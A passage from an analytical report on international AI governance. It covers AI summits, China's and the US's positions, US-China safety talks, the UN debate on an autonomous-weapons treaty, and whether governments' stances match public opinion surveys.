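Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, which produce voluntary declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised research and cooperation on these risks but set no limits.

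In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. Its objections were to the statement rather than to international rules in general, and it had signed the Council of Europe convention five months earlier.

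The American refusal did reflect a broader change. In those five months, the United States went from signing a binding convention to declining a voluntary statement. The main difference was a new president, which suggests that a government's position can be less stable than it looks on the scale.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Few governments would object to those adjectives, so the declaration does little to show which ones back binding rules. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

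Even voluntary safety rules received less attention in 2026 than before. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 countries updated the Hiroshima AI Process, their voluntary reporting framework, in May, but the leaders' texts from the June summit didn't mention it. The leaders focused on protecting children, supply chains and infrastructure.

At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, at the same summit. Governments can evidently join an American initiative without sharing the American view of regulation.

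### China's proposals

China offers an international organisation rather than a set of limits. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, when China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In Geneva a year later, China's industry minister described the plan as balancing development and safety. He proposed equal rights to develop AI, open-source cooperation, and governance based on broad international consensus.

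Most of the new organisation's members come from the Global South. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 nations formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, so China is presumably the 29th signatory of the founding agreement. Tanner and colleagues summarise an expert discussion in which speakers noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Some thought the organisation was for show and offered no clear commitments. If they are right, the agreement may be formally binding but require very little of its signatories.

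China goes somewhat beyond sharing. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference calls on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, the most advanced ones. But a chair's statement creates no obligations, and this one leaves each country to decide what safeguards are enough.

A wider coalition supports much of the Chinese programme. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, for which Zambia spoke in Geneva, said all countries have an equal right to design, develop and use AI. It urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that breach international law, wording that developing countries often use to object to sanctions and export controls. It also wanted countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data.

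The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, and they wanted that governance to respect national sovereignty and give developing countries better access to AI. They did not propose to cap the most advanced systems.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

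A limit on the most advanced models would achieve little without the United States and China. The UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Direct talks between the two governments could therefore matter more than a General Assembly vote.

After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the first session would deal with safety risks. It would be the first official meeting between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

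Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

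If an AI system in one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials could use a safety channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a channel only carries information and doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi disagreed again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, and Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

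The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, neither government can easily hold the other to the agreement, which would not apply to civilian AI anyway.

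These contacts don't move either government up the scale, because neither has offered to accept a limit on its own civilian models.

### Eleven governments on the scale

The table uses the four steps from the beginning: 1 for binding limits, 2 for voluntary rules, 3 for sharing without limits, and 4 for rejecting international rules. Many governments fall between two steps. The placements for Eswatini, Bahrain and Kenya are the least certain, because each rests on one short speech.

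| Government | Place on the scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eswatini | Between 1 and 2, closer to 1 | Asked for rules enforceable across borders, but proposed no specific cap |
| Norway | Between 1 and 2 | Signed the Council of Europe convention and will apply its obligations to companies |
| European Union | Between 1 and 2 | Ratified the convention, but asked for no new treaty in Geneva |
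| United Kingdom | Between 1 and 2, closer to 2 | Signed the convention but has not ratified it; declined the Paris statement |
| Japan | Between 1 and 2, closer to 2 | Signed the convention but has not ratified it |
| Bahrain | 2, possibly moving towards 1 | Exploratory work on a study for a global AI treaty |
| Kenya | Between 2 and 3 | Wants a common safety baseline and affordable computing power |
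| India | Between 2 and 3 | Supports common principles, but wants to close gaps in capacity first |
| China | 3, with some support for 2 | Founded an organisation for sharing AI; asks countries to strengthen their own safeguards |
| Indonesia | 3, with some support for 2 | "Capacity before compliance" |
| United States | 4 | Voted against the UN panel's members; accepts only voluntary cooperation and direct talks |

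## Who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Many governments that show no interest in limiting civilian AI want a treaty limiting its use in weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that at a UN conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban. Russia and the United States resisted, and the conference settled for two more years of work on an agreement that may not be binding.

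### The proposal

Most supporters want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used with meaningful human control, ban those designed to target people, and regulate the rest. According to *Beyond Killer Robots*, control is meaningful only if a person follows how the weapon is behaving, can watch it as it operates and override it if it makes a mistake, and is accountable for the results. A soldier with two seconds to approve each target on a screen is formally in charge but doesn't have meaningful control by that standard.

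Such a treaty would ban a drone that targets people by their body heat. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably stay legal, because it aims at objects and the crew can switch it off. But the treaty might restrict where and for how long the gun could operate.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports this approach. Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross has also called for binding rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters don't all want the same treaty. Egypt, for example, would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other risky military uses of AI.

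### Two forums with different rules

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks began in May 2014. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using the consensus rule to prevent progress.

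The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country has a veto there. Its resolutions on weapons don't bind states, but it can start negotiations on a binding treaty, as it did for the one banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. A majority can therefore write a treaty without the major military powers but can't make them join it.

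### The votes at the General Assembly

The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. For 2023, the table shows the countries that voted against or abstained in the committee, as listed in the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). For 2024 and 2025, it shows those that did so in the full Assembly, as listed in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

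| Year | In favour (committee) | In favour (Assembly) | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 countries |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |

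In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty.

The number of votes in favour is a poor measure of changes in opinion, because much of the variation comes from attendance. The 2023 Assembly vote took place three days before Christmas. In 2024 the total rose by five between the committee and the Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes.

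Some countries changed their votes between the 2023 and 2025 resolutions. The United States voted in favour under President Biden in 2023 and against under President Trump in 2025. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. India moved the other way, from voting against to voting in favour.

India's change doesn't mean it now wants a treaty. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), its Permanent Mission to the UN thanked the resolution's sponsors for accommodating India's concerns. India still wanted to keep the subject within the conventional weapons convention, where it has a veto, and to leave open whether the result would be binding. The sponsors may have changed the resolution to suit India at least as much as India changed its position.

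### How many countries want a treaty?

A vote for these resolutions is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asks the convention's parties to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It notes Guterres's call for a binding treaty but doesn't endorse it. Some governments have voted in favour while openly opposing treaty negotiations. At the first vote, the United States and Australia both said the time was not right for a binding instrument, according to the meeting record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023).

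Statements in favour of a treaty are better evidence. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 supporters halfway through the November 2026 conference. That is 65 fewer than voted for the resolution a few weeks earlier, though some supporters of a treaty may not belong to the convention or may not have spoken. It is still far more than the handful of governments that raised the idea of binding rules on civilian AI at the Geneva dialogue in July.

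Much of the demand comes from Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a conference in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September. West African governments made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. A government may sign a regional declaration to avoid standing apart from its neighbours, so agreement can look stronger than it is. Argentina, for example, abstained on the 2025 resolution.

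Some rich countries are also among the keenest supporters. Austria sponsored the 2024 resolution and joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that negotiations begin after the 2026 conference. None of the seven is a major military power. They wanted to finish the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

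China is hard to place on this subject too. It abstained in 2023 and 2025, but in a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal systems that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and give up very little.

Governments are more reluctant to promise human control when the promise affects their nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. France and Britain, which did not oppose the resolution on autonomous weapons, voted against this one, as did Russia and the United States.

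### The arguments

Opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that the laws of war fully apply to autonomous weapons and don't need updating. It opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. The United States took a milder position that year, arguing that governments had to work out how existing law applies before they could responsibly negotiate a new treaty. It had already submitted draft articles for this purpose with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

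Supporters reply that the laws of war depend on a person deciding whether to attack. Someone has to tell fighters from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If a drone mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, the commander who sent it and the programmer who wrote its software can both deny that they decided to attack him. A treaty could settle in advance who must supervise the weapon and who is responsible for its mistakes.

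The argument for clarifying the law first is reasonable but less persuasive after 12 years of talks. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Iran had cited the lack of a clear definition as one reason for abstaining in 2023.

Some opponents also argue that autonomous weapons could be more humane than soldiers. Russia said that they can make fewer errors than human operators and that they help with defence, counterterrorism and the threat from mines. Israel has argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Supporters of a treaty partly accept this argument in the 2025 resolution, which recognises that new technologies might help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

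Many supporters, however, would object to a machine deciding to kill a person even if it never killed the wrong person. Egypt's delegate said that even if an algorithm can determine what is legal, "it can never determine what is ethical". Someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would instead need evidence of how these weapons perform in real wars, where smoke, broken sensors and enemy deception make targets harder to identify.

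The argument from accuracy is also weaker against the two-part proposal than against a complete ban, because a treaty that bans weapons aimed at people could still permit systems that intercept missiles or clear mines. The main disagreement is over weapons that search for soldiers. Armies may value these because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

Military advantage probably matters more to the states resisting a treaty than their legal arguments suggest. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Egypt blamed the lack of progress on some states' "misguided belief" that they can keep absolute dominance.

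Supporters say any advantage will be temporary. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The 2025 resolution mentions the danger of an arms race and of the weapons reaching armed groups. A treaty between governments wouldn't bind those groups directly, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they might steal or buy.

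Verification is a more serious problem for supporters. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that doesn't. An army could comply with the treaty in peacetime, then use a software update to remove the need for human approval when war begins. Governments might detect some violations from battlefield wreckage or recordings, but only after an attack.

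### Whether to leave the convention

Russia calls the convention's expert group the only suitable forum, because all the main countries developing these weapons take part in it. In 2023 the United States also opposed any parallel process, and Australia and South Korea took similar positions. They have a point, since a treaty that omits the countries with the most advanced weapons would leave most of those weapons unrestricted. But the consensus rule that keeps Russia participating also lets it block anything the other countries agree on.

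Supporters could follow the example of the Oslo Process, in which governments that wanted to ban cluster bombs negotiated a treaty outside the UN and completed it in 2008. At the UN's First Committee in 2023, 139 countries voted for a resolution supporting the cluster bomb treaty. Only Russia voted against, but 35 countries abstained, including India, Israel, South Korea and the United States.

Negotiating outside the UN could also lose the support of some countries that want limits. Egypt abstained on the cluster bomb resolution partly because governments had negotiated the treaty outside the UN, and it wants talks on autonomous weapons to stay within the UN. Pakistan objected to the cluster bomb treaty for the same reason. Negotiating under the General Assembly would meet that objection and still avoid the veto.

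Treaties without the main military powers can also be fragile. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and by December 2025 several of its members reportedly intended to leave. A government that gives up a weapon may want it back when a neighbour that still has it becomes threatening.

### The November 2026 conference

Guterres had wanted governments to begin negotiating a treaty in 2026, his last year in office. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was their main opportunity to do so.

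Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda, and delegates spent the week in informal talks. The talks ran through the final night and ended just before 5 a.m. on the last day.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said the text omits the word "negotiate" and that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. Ziegler reports that the United States was among the countries opposing a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

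Officials and campaigners disagree about how much this achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also considered it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

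The mandate is a small advance, because the expert group's previous task was only to draft elements of an instrument. But "instrument" could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and any party can still veto the final text. The new mandate may matter most as a test of the convention, since Rauf expects countries that strongly support a treaty to consider leaving if the next two years produce nothing meaningful.

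### What the public thinks of military AI

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents considered six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set of three, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a human involved in the decision in another, and acted on its own in the third.

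Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones and fell as the AI became more independent. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. The proposed treaty would similarly ban some weapons with little or no human control but permit many other military uses of AI.

*Beyond Killer Robots* also tested three explanations for people's opinions: their general view of AI, their moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions, and their willingness to use military force. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support across the six uses. People more willing to use force were also more supportive. Moral objections mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force.

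People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. Some of them may think that if AI is dangerous, their own army should have it. Fear of a particular enemy seems to have a similar effect, since Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. The link between perceived risk and support could also arise because some respondents give high ratings to everything.

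People who support these weapons may also support a treaty. A Finn might want her army to have autonomous drones as long as Russia has them, but prefer that neither country had them. The survey had questions about uses of military AI but none about an agreement that would bind both sides.

The nine publics are also a poor guide to opinion in the regions that most want a treaty, because none of them is in Latin America or Africa. An older Ipsos poll of 28 countries found that 61% of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots commissioned that poll and published it in 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion made drones central to Ukraine's defence.

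## Do governments' positions match their publics' mood?

Among the countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey, those with worried publics are much more likely to have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention than those with hopeful ones. An average of 44% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI across the 15 countries that have signed, compared with 66% across the 17 that have not. This is consistent with governments following the public mood, but the gap shrinks when countries not yet eligible to sign are excluded, and it disappears in the Pew Research Center's data.

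The large international surveys don't ask whether people want binding limits on AI, so this comparison uses people's general mood about AI instead. It therefore tests both whether that mood matches the policy people want and whether governments' positions match that policy.

### Who signed the AI convention

The averages count every EU member as a signatory because the European Union signed. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026, but neither Ipsos nor Pew polled there, so these newest signatures don't change the result.

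Twelve of the 17 non-signatories, including Brazil, China and India, are not yet eligible to sign. The other five, Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, took part in the negotiations and could sign now. On average, 60% of people in these five countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Comparing the signatories with only these five narrows the gap from 21 points to 16.

Leaving out the ineligible countries means that every country compared could have signed, but the signatories and the five non-signatories still differ in other ways. Most of the signatories are rich, while Australia is the only rich country among the five. Governments also chose whether to join the negotiations, so the comparison covers only those interested enough to help write the text.

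Five countries are too few to prove much, because a single signature could change the result. The 2025 Ipsos figures given earlier for 12 countries illustrate this. Of those countries, Germany (49%), Japan (48%), Britain (43%) and the United States (42%) have signed, and they average 45.5%. Mexico (70%), Turkey (66%) and Australia (47%) are eligible but have not signed, and they average 61%. If Mexico signed, the averages would become 50.4% and 56.5%, and the gap would shrink from 15.5 points to about 6.

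Mexico may be slow to sign. Ten of the 21 signatories signed on the first day, in September 2024, but Canada and Japan took five months and Albania took 21 months. A government that has not signed after two years may oppose the treaty, or it may have many treaties to review and few lawyers to review them.

The United States signed, but its current government rejects global AI rules. Counting it as a non-signatory cuts the 2026 gap between signatories and eligible non-signatories from 16 points to 12.

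### The same comparison with Pew's figures

Pew's figures are a useful check because its samples include people who are rarely online. The table shows the percentages of people mainly concerned and mainly excited about AI in all 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues covered. Its last column marks the governments that *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) lists as opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. The other governments either support a treaty or have not taken a clear position.

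| Country | Concerned | Excited | AI convention | Weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | Signed | Opposes |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | Signed (EU) | |
| Australia | 49 | 13 | Eligible, not signed | Opposes |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | Not yet eligible | |
| Greece | 47 | 10 | Signed (EU) | |
| Canada | 45 | 9 | Signed | |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 13 | Signed | Opposes |
| Argentina | 39 | 13 | Eligible, not signed | |
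| Spain | 39 | 19 | Signed (EU) | |
| Poland | 37 | 15 | Signed (EU) | Opposes |
| Mexico | 35 | 13 | Eligible, not signed | |
| France | 35 | 15 | Signed (EU) | |
| Netherlands | 34 | 16 | Signed (EU) | |
| Hungary | 33 | 18 | Signed (EU) | |
| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | Not yet eligible | |
| Kenya | 31 | 17 | Not yet eligible | |
| Sweden | 31 | 22 | Signed (EU) | |
| South Africa | 30 | 18 | Not yet eligible | |
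| Germany | 29 | 17 | Signed (EU) | |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | Signed | Opposes |
| Turkey | 26 | 19 | Eligible, not signed | |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | Not yet eligible | |
| Israel | 21 | 29 | Signed | Opposes |
| India | 19 | 16 | Not yet eligible | Opposes |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | Not yet eligible | Opposes |

On average, 37% of people in the 14 signatory countries are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% in the 11 other countries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The average share who are mainly excited is 16% in both groups.

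Even the gap in concern between signatories and non-signatories comes entirely from countries that can't sign yet. In the seven ineligible countries, an average of 29% of people are mainly concerned about AI. In the four that could sign but haven't (Argentina, Australia, Mexico and Turkey), the average is 37%, the same as among the signatories.

Counting the European Union as one signatory doesn't change the result much either. Nine of the 14 signatories are EU members covered by one signature, so the 14 countries represent only six decisions. Treating the nine as one country with their average level of concern gives 36.7% for the signatories, still almost equal to the 37.3% for the four countries that did not sign.

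The Ipsos gap among eligible countries therefore depends on the survey. It could reflect a real difference in how people feel about AI products, but Ipsos's online samples probably exaggerate public enthusiasm in some countries, including Mexico and Turkey.

### Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons allow a better test, because any government can take a position on a weapons treaty and many have. Fleck's list comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. It shows 127 countries supporting a treaty, 53 undeclared and 12 opposed: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

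In the 2026 Ipsos data, the publics of governments that oppose limits on AI are less hopeful on average than other publics, the reverse of what we would expect if hopeful publics made governments resist limits. In the eight opposing countries that Ipsos polled, an average of 52% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 57% in the other 24. Without India, where 80% do, the average for the opposing countries falls to 48%.

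Pew's data are weak evidence of the opposite pattern. In the eight opposing countries in the table, an average of 32% of people are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 36% in the other 17. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. The opponents include South Korea, the country with the least concern, and the United States, one of the two countries with the most.

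The sign of the correlation reverses in one survey but not the other, as one would expect if there were little or no relationship. A moderate relationship is still possible. The Pew figures give a correlation of 0.17 between a less worried public and opposition to a treaty, but with only 25 countries the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.53. A chain of three reasonably strong links would produce a correlation of 0.13, which is well within that range.

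The measure of government positions is also crude. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August. A few weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations. More than 50 governments apparently favoured a treaty but had not called for negotiations on one.

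The list may also omit some opponents. France and Germany resisted being bound at the November 2026 conference, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, which summarises Guardian reporting. Moving both to the opposing side hardly changes the Pew averages, which stay at 32% and 36%.

### The choice of vote can decide the answer

A researcher who used UN votes from 2023 instead of stated positions could have found strong support for the theory. India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in committee that year, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. In the 2026 Ipsos data, an average of 70% of people in these four countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with about 53% in the other 28. In the Pew data, an average of 22% are mainly concerned about AI in India, Israel and Turkey, compared with 36% elsewhere.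 Three countries picked at random from Pew's 25 would have an average that low less than one time in a hundred.

The pattern had disappeared by the 2025 Assembly vote. India had joined the supporters, while Argentina, Poland and the United States were no longer among them. In the five Pew countries that voted against or abstained (Argentina, Israel, Poland, Turkey and the United States), an average of 34.6% of respondents were mainly concerned, compared with 34.7% in the other 20. The opinion figures are the same for both votes, so the change comes entirely from how governments voted.

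The November 2026 committee vote on the UN's role in AI governance appears to support the opposite conclusion, that worried publics make governments resist international governance, but the objections may have had other causes. Russia introduced the draft, and EconoTimes names Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that objected. An average of 42% of people in these five countries are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 35% for all 25 countries. Mexico, where 35% are mainly concerned, voted in favour. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and some governments may have been reluctant to support a Russian text.

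### When governments change their minds

Following one country over time avoids many of the problems of comparing different countries. The United States' wealth and culture didn't change much between 2023 and 2026, so they can't explain why its position changed. The table shows the share of people who told Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, along with some of their government's actions that year.

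| Year | American public | American government | British public | British government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37% | Voted for the autonomous weapons resolution | 46% | Hosted the first AI safety summit |
| 2025 | 42% | Declined the Paris statement; voted against the weapons resolution | 43% | Declined the Paris statement |
| 2026 | 38% | Voted against the members of the UN scientific panel | 38% | Voted for the panel's members |

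American optimism was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the government's position changed greatly. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asked countries to stop using AI systems that can't operate in compliance with human rights law. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the US National Security Advisor said its adoption would be a "historic step forward". Within two years the United States had voted against an advisory panel.

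American optimism about AI rose five points between 2023 and 2025, just as the US government turned against international rules, but this is weak evidence that public mood influenced the government's position. The rise was only slightly larger than sampling error would explain, and it had mostly disappeared a year later without any softening in that position. Pew also found Americans at least as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2025.

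The United States changed its position on weapons less than the votes suggest, because it already opposed negotiating a treaty in 2023. Its position on civilian AI changed more.

Perhaps governments follow their own supporters instead of the average citizen. A new president, answering to different supporters, could then change the American position even if overall public opinion stayed the same. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. But a Republican was president at the time, and people tend to trust a government they voted for. People who trust the government to regulate AI may also want it to sign a treaty.

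British optimism about AI fell eight points between 2023 and 2026, too large a drop to be sampling error in samples of about 1,000. That should have made the government keener on limits. Yet Britain, which hosted the first safety summit, later declined to sign the Paris statement, and it opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The timing makes Britain a weaker counterexample than it first appears. When Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, its public's optimism had probably fallen by only about three points, which could be sampling error. Britain had signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, and it later voted for the UN panel. Its government seems to have kept roughly the same position while its public became less optimistic.

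German optimism fell even more sharply in 2026, but the government still resisted a binding commitment on weapons in November, if BriefTea's summary is right. Foreign policy may take several years to respond to public opinion, however, and the German fall is too recent to test that. This objection applies less to the American case, because a delay can't explain why the government changed its position when public opinion had hardly changed.

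### What people want from international rules

General mood may be the wrong thing to measure. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment tests the match more directly, because it measured how much people preferred international AI rules to national ones. That preference was weakest among the Chinese and American publics. The four-step scale covers five of the countries in the experiment, counting Germany through the European Union, and the Chinese and American governments rank lowest of the five.

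The Indian, German and British publics preferred international rules, and all three governments accept at least voluntary rules or common principles. But India's government is the least willing of the three to accept restraint, even though its public had the strongest preference for international rules.

This is the best evidence that governments' positions resemble what their publics want, but five countries could easily match by chance. Governments could also be influencing their publics. If Americans hear their president describe global rules as a threat to the country, some of them will probably start to prefer national ones.

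### Which countries don't fit

The next table sorts 13 governments by whether they support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The supporters include Brazil, which joined Austria and Chile in recommending negotiations as early as 2018, according to Human Rights Watch. A table for civilian AI would be almost useless, because hardly any government asks for binding limits on it.

A public counts as hopeful if more than half of respondents in the 2025 Ipsos survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Israel's classification is based on Pew's figures because the Ipsos survey did not cover it, and Poland's is also based on Pew's. Austria, Belgium and Ireland count as worried because the Ipsos averages for Europe are low, so their classifications are less certain.

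| | Government supports a weapons treaty | Government opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful public** | Brazil, Mexico | India, Israel, South Korea |
| **Worried public** | Austria, Belgium, Ireland | Australia, Japan, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Governments' positions match their publics' mood in six of the 13 countries, about as many as chance would produce. A match means that a hopeful public has a government that opposes a treaty, or a worried public has a government that supports one. The seven exceptions are Brazil and Mexico, where the public is hopeful but the government wants limits, and Australia, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the public is worried but the government resists limits.

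China isn't in the table because its government has proposed banning some autonomous weapons but abstains on the resolutions. The government's position would match its public's hopeful mood if judged by the abstentions, but not by the proposal.

The theory fits better if a public counts as worried when the share of people mainly concerned in Pew's survey is above 34%, the median for the 25 countries. Brazil (48%) and Mexico (35%) then become worried publics whose governments want a treaty, and Japan (28%) becomes a hopeful public whose government doesn't. Nine of the 13 countries would fit, though Mexico would do so by only one percentage point. Coin tosses would match at least nine about 13% of the time.

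In both surveys, people in Australia, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States are worried about AI, but their governments oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Australia, Poland and the United Kingdom are all military allies of the United States.

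## What else explains the positions governments take?

Public mood can't explain why some governments, such as the American one, resist limits on AI even though their publics are worried about it. A government may resist limits because its companies or armed forces are ahead in AI, or because its country is behind and wants to catch up. It may support limits because it already regulates technology at home and wants other countries to do the same.

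### Countries with the most to lose

A limit on the most powerful AI models would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies, because they build most of those models. We would therefore expect the United States and China to resist limits, and countries without such companies to accept them more easily.

In September 2026 governments divided much as this explanation predicts. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders of Finland and Norway were among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation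 of AI*, 2026). The call goes further than anything these governments requested at the Geneva dialogue in July, though mandatory testing would not cap how powerful models may become.

Indonesia doesn't fit. It has no leading AI developer to protect, but its minister still asked in Geneva for "capacity before compliance".

### Why the United States refuses

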